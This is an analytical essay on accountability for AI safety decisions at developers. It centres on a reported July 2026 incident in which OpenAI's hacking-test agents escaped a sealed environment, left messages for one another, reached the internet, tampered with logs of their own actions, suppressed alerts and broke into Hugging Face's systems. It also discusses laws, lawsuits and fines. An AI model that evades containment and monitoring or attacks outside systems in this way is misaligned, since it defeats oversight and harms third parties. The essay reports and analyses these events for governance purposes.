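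Developers could fix that problem by measuring performance per character on the same text. They would need a text that no model had seen in training, and someone independent to keep it secret. According to InfoCom, Pachocki accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own models' scores, but they come from the company's internal code and outsiders can't verify them.

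More fundamentally, perplexity doesn't measure danger. A model can get better at hacking through reinforcement learning while its predictions of ordinary text hardly change. OpenAI would also use other evaluations, but those bring back the ambiguity. The company accepts that interpreting the standards will require some judgement, and Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot", according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

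The proposal also doesn't specify who could revise the shared criteria. If the largest developers could revise them by agreement, they could relax a threshold together when all their models approached it. Each would have less reason to object than if a single rival had relaxed its own threshold.

### How to tell whether criteria bind

Keeping a public log of changes, as Anthropic does, is the easiest test to meet. Readers can see that version 3.0 came two weeks after a difficult decision about a threshold, which they couldn't have learned if the company had silently replaced the document. A log can't prevent a company from making a convenient revision, only expose it. It would be more useful if each entry also named the approver and the models the company was testing at the time.

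One way to prevent this is to let developers tighten their criteria alone but require consent to loosen them, from a regulator or perhaps a body such as Anthropic's Trust. A looser threshold could also apply only to models whose training starts after the change. Halden could then still raise its threshold on Sunday night, but the new threshold wouldn't apply to the model it wants to release on Monday. If the old test really was obsolete, the outside body could grant an exception and publish its reasons.

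OpenAI's safety committee partly makes up for the lack of such a rule, because it can halt a release that the company's thresholds would allow. This protects the public only as far as the committee is willing to use that power.

A company's refusal to proceed is more convincing than a document if the refusal hurts the company and a rule caused it. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision had nothing to do with any security incident. The delay probably hurt the company, but version 3.1 of its policy lets it pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, so the delay is evidence of caution rather than of a binding rule.

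OpenAI's treatment of Astra in August comes closer. Its framework had required safeguards during the development of Critical models since April 2025, well before Astra approached that level. When Astra did, OpenAI kept a significant number of its training and testing jobs on hold until they met stricter security requirements, and said this came at great cost. But the attack on Hugging Face might have led to the same pause without the framework. A clearer case would be a company that held back a model its executives wanted to release, named the rule that required this, and left that rule in place for the next model.

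## Who answers when a gate is unclear, disputed or bypassed?

When a gate fails, it can be hard to find the person who should answer for it, even if everyone agrees on the rule. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it may be difficult, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result.

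The same thing can happen at a developer. Suppose a tester at Halden, the invented developer, reports that attackers got past the filter 12 times. A manager summarizes this as "minor filter issues", and the chief executive reads the summary and approves the launch. Neither the tester nor the manager made that decision, and the chief executive made it without knowing about the 12 attacks.

Thompson wanted to judge people by what they themselves did or failed to do, and to excuse them if they couldn't have known better or had no real choice. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top even for things that person couldn't have known. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that treats someone who objected the same as someone who ignored the objection. Halden's chief executive might not be excused, since a careful approver would have asked what the filter issues were.

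### No approver, divided approvers and a skipped review

If a gate has no named approver, each person can honestly believe that somebody else gave permission. Questions should go to the managers who set up the process without naming an approver, and to anyone who went ahead knowing that nobody had approved.

A disagreement between approvers is easier to resolve if the rules specify who prevails. Under OpenAI's training guidelines, any one of three managers can stop a run. Under its 2025 framework for releases, the chief executive can proceed against the advisers' recommendation. Both rules make it clear who made the decision. If two people must decide together and no rule covers disagreement, each can later blame the other for the delay or the launch.

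Whoever skips a gate is the first to answer for it, but the approvers may share the blame if they find out and don't act. After Microsoft's unapproved GPT-4 test in India, for example, the joint Deployment Safety Board did nothing to stop a wider launch, according to Daniel Kokotajlo. If he is right, its members were partly responsible for that launch, though not for the test.

### Decisions before and after the Hugging Face attack

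In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped a sealed environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Most of what is known about the decisions around the attack comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. OpenAI wrote it while under investigation, and the outside researchers who examined the attack did not check the report's claims.

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. One of the two models was a research prototype that the company had trained to be very persistent and never meant to release. The technical report explains why OpenAI tests models this way, but doesn't name anyone who approved the test conditions. The approval chain in OpenAI's 2025 framework mostly covers releases, so the tests may not have needed an approver.

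The first warning came in May, when an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another on a shared software service and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using an improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop.

The agents' activity knocked out the shared service on 4 July. Responders then found that agents had taken control of it, so they took it offline. A rebuilt version was running by 6 July. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again the next day. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

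Responders identified a message board on 27 June, more than a week before the tests resumed. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know in early July that the message board existed or why it mattered, so the finding apparently didn't reach the people with the most authority to act on it. Executives had also received the two employees' earlier emails about poor monitoring.

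Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as an ordinary customer worried about its own data. A separate alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to investigate their own agents, and on 20 July they found the connection and told Hugging Face. OpenAI announced it publicly on 21 July. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know about the breach for about a week. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

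| Question | What is public | What isn't public |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the test conditions? | OpenAI's reason for switching off safeguards | The approver, and whether the tests needed one |
| Who had a warning? | An internal team in May, on-call staff in June, responders in July | Whom the May team told |
| Who let the tests continue? | On-call staff advised on 27 June against requiring a stop | Who made the final decision that day |
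| Who restarted the tests? | Hacking tests resumed on 7 July | Who approved this, and what that person knew |
| Who reported the attack? | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July | Whether OpenAI also filed a report under California's AI law |

The decision to restart on 7 July may be the most important of these gaps. Responders knew by then that agents had taken over an internal service, so an approver had a concrete reason to ask what else the agents had been doing. If a senior manager asked and got a wrong answer, whoever investigated is mostly responsible, but if nobody had to ask, the people who designed the process are responsible.

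OpenAI has since promised to "clarify decision rights" for such incidents, including who can pause an activity, isolate a system or approve its return to service. This suggests that these powers weren't clear in July. Under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for serious alerts, an alert like the one on 27 June might now stop a test by default, but someone would still have to decide when to restart it.

### Who has answered so far

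In the first days, OpenAI mostly answered as a company. Fortune (2026) reported in July that a spokesperson promised a review overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee, while the president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions because the company was still investigating.

At a New York Times conference in November, Sam Altman called the attack a complete mistake, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026). He said OpenAI had moved a quarter of its product engineers to security work, and he rejected California's claim that the company had tested a dangerous product without proper oversight. He also defended releasing systems gradually, arguing that some risks appear only in real use.

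This defence doesn't fit the incident well, because the prototype wasn't a product and OpenAI hadn't released it. Altman deserves some credit for taking questions in public, but he answered for OpenAI as a whole. No manager is publicly known to have taken responsibility for the test conditions, the advice in June or the restart.

The outside investigation couldn't fill this gap. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in detail why the agents joined the attack. But OpenAI set the dates they would cover, and the company's own investigation and its plans to fix the problems were out of scope. The public therefore learned far more about the agents' reasoning than about the managers' reasoning.

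Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who concentrate on "rogue" agents, instead of the test environment and management's decisions, may end up helping OpenAI defend itself. The danger is real, but studying the agents is also useful, because engineers can't prevent a repeat without knowing what the agents were trying to do.

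Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants a law requiring companies to publish both what engineers asked for and what the agents did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Forlini noted that OpenAI's technical report left out the instructions its researchers gave the agents. Those instructions would help show whether the researchers did anything to encourage the actions that the company later called unintended.

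### California's duty to follow a published framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, legally requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. They must also report certain serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Singer and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify" because companies design their own practices while the government gets the means to check their claims.

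The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The penalty applies to the developer, not to the approver who broke the framework. By August, OpenAI was taking in more than $40 billion a year, or about $1 million every 13 minutes.

The duty to follow a framework is also only as strict as the framework. If Halden promises to test its filter with 1,000 attacks and runs only 400, the violation is easy to prove, but a violation of a promise to test "as appropriate" may be impossible to prove. The penalty could therefore encourage companies to write vaguer promises, unless the state insists on specific ones.

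It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the July attack. SB 53's category for losing control of a model requires death or bodily injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Some of the agents tampered with records of their own actions during a test of hacking rather than deception. A regulator could therefore argue that this category applied, and OpenAI could argue that the risk of catastrophe was too small.

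SB 53 also protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with authority over the matter. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

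### New York, the European Union and the size of the fines

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California usually requires. The Act has no whistleblower section comparable to California's, so staff in New York will have to rely on general labour law.

The EU can impose much larger fines. Under its AI Act, it can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in sales could be fined up to $600 million. Since August 2026, EU whistleblowing rules have also protected people who report violations of the Act.

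But these powers might not have helped in July. The Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. As The Next Web points out, that duty applies only once a model is on the market, and the prototype never was. The duty might cover GPT-5.6, which played a smaller part in the attack, if OpenAI was already selling it in Europe. The Commission also could not fine such developers until 2 August, weeks after the attack.

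| Law | Maximum fine | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | In force; no fine over the attack known |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission can fine developers; no fine over the attack known |
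| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | The state is suing OpenAI |

### Investigations and lawsuits since the attack

Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). By early November, Nguyen and colleagues had also listed inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Montana and Florida.

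California has gone furthest. On 16 November, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance (a serious interference with public safety or other shared rights) and violating the Unfair Competition Law. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety. This shifts the focus from the agents to the managers, as Nguyen and colleagues had wanted.

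*California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation. If a court counted one violation for each of the 80 incidents Bonta mentions, the total would be $200,000. But courts can count each misleading statement separately, which is how Johnson & Johnson ended up owing California about $302 million over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. Bonta also claims that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, so the total could be far more than $200,000.

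Any fine may matter less than the other remedies Bonta wants. The Associated Press reported that he has asked the judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. Unlike a fine, a court order could require a named approver for every hacking test. The profits would be hard to calculate because the prototype never went on sale.

Neither CBS News nor the Associated Press mentions a claim under SB 53, the state's main AI safety law. If the suit doesn't include one, the state's largest AI safety case doesn't directly involve that law. OpenAI is contesting the suit, and no court had ruled on the claims by early December.

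Florida has sued Altman personally as well as OpenAI. The lawsuit claims that they knowingly released ChatGPT while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office. The claims concern harm to ChatGPT's users, not the attack on Hugging Face. Even so, an executive who could be sued personally over a decision has a reason to ask more questions before making it.

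### The three dismissed safety researchers

Investigators often depend on employees to tell them who knew what. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the inquiry into the attack.

Korbak and two colleagues wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council because these bodies oversee safety at the company. They denied leaking a story about new model designs whose reasoning would be harder to monitor, and said the leak had undermined their work on an agreement between companies to limit such designs.

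The letter gives a separate explanation for each of them. Korbak spoke often with outside investigators because the inquiry needed it, while "internal policies were being developed in real time". Balesni discussed the agreement with other companies and safety groups. He says board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove that access, but it failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

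OpenAI replied with an internal memo and a public statement, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The 9 October statement, quoted by Financial Express, says an investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also describes a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the letter covers. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said it forgives good-faith mistakes and doesn't dismiss anyone for speaking up.

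Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published the policies or its findings. A company can have good reasons for keeping an employment matter private, and one that holds dangerous models has to take leaks seriously. The researchers have an interest in describing their conduct favourably. They say OpenAI never asked them about one of the accusations in circulation, which involves a memo for the board.

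The two sides may also be talking about different rules. A policy against reading an executive's email can be clear while a policy on what to tell METR during an unprecedented inquiry is still a draft. OpenAI's statement covers all three people together, so their former colleagues can't tell what conduct each of them lost their job over. A cautious employee may respond by telling outside assessors only what a manager has approved in writing.

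SB 53 would only partly help such an employee. It protects reports to the attorney general, but not conversations with METR or another private assessor, even though an assessor might understand the problem faster. The law covers reports of dangers and violations, but much of what safety researchers discuss with outsiders is ordinary technical work. None of the three said in the letter that they were reporting a violation.

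The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A useful rule would list what staff may share without asking, and name someone who must answer other requests in writing within, say, one working day. A researcher who asked on Friday to show METR a log would have an answer by Monday, which both sides could refer to later. A security team could still refuse, but the written refusal would identify who made the decision.

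### What would change an approver's behaviour

An approver can face personal consequences, see the company pay a penalty, or have to explain the decision in public. These forms of accountability can all fail, usually for different reasons.

How well a fine deters a company depends heavily on the size of the fine. Suppose a manager at Halden can stop a suspicious test for two weeks, which would delay a launch and cost the company $40 million. If the test continues, there is a 5% chance of an incident for which the state would fine Halden. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the expected fine is $50,000, which is too small to have much effect on the decision. With a maximum of $600 million, the expected fine is $30 million, still less than the cost of the delay. If the chance of an incident were 10%, the expected fine would be $60 million and stopping would be cheaper. But the manager pays neither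 the fine nor the cost of the delay, and may get a bonus for launching on time.

Personal responsibility deals with that problem more directly. Since 2016, British banks have had to tell regulators which senior manager is responsible for each important activity. When TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many lost access to their accounts. Regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023, they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure the main supplier was ready. This is close to a failure at an approval gate, and the regulator could identify who should have checked.

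The fine came five years after the failure, too late to protect TSB's customers. Most banks told regulators in a survey that the regime improves behaviour, but they had an incentive to say so. Personal penalties may also lead managers to avoid receiving warnings they could be punished for ignoring, or to get a junior colleague to sign instead. At OpenAI, the easiest people to blame for continuing the test in June would be the on-call staff, who probably had little say over the design of the test or its monitoring. A sensible rule would hold a senior manager responsible for the test conditions and for making sure that warnings reach someone who can act on them.

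Axios reported that, in the weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems during tests. This is an encouraging sign for public reporting, but it is hard to know how much OpenAI's example influenced them, since both companies may have had other reasons to come forward.

But openness also has disadvantages for companies. Bonta's suit cites OpenAI's own report, from early October, that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A rival that kept a similar discovery secret would have given him less to use. In a footnote to their account of the attack, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew their investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

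A legal duty to report would weaken the incentive to stay quiet, because silence would be a violation. The reports would have to describe decisions as well as agents: who approved the test, who got each warning, and who allowed it to restart. California's incident reports are confidential, and the state will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027, so the reports will put little public pressure on any particular approver.

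Of the three, holding a named senior manager personally responsible seems most likely to change how an approver decides, as long as the company has to record its decisions. Without that record, a regulator would have to reconstruct the decisions from memories and old messages. Fines as small as SB 53's seem likely to have the least effect. This is a judgement from a few cases, because no known study compares how approvers at AI developers behave under different penalties. SB 53 had been in force for six months when the agents attacked Hugging Face, which shows only that it didn't prevent this attack.

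Researchers could learn more if developers disclosed how often approvers delayed a test or a launch before and after these laws took effect. California's suit may produce better evidence about the July attack than any voluntary report, because the state can demand internal messages and question managers under oath, including about who approved the restart on 7 July. If the two sides settle first, much of that evidence may never become public.
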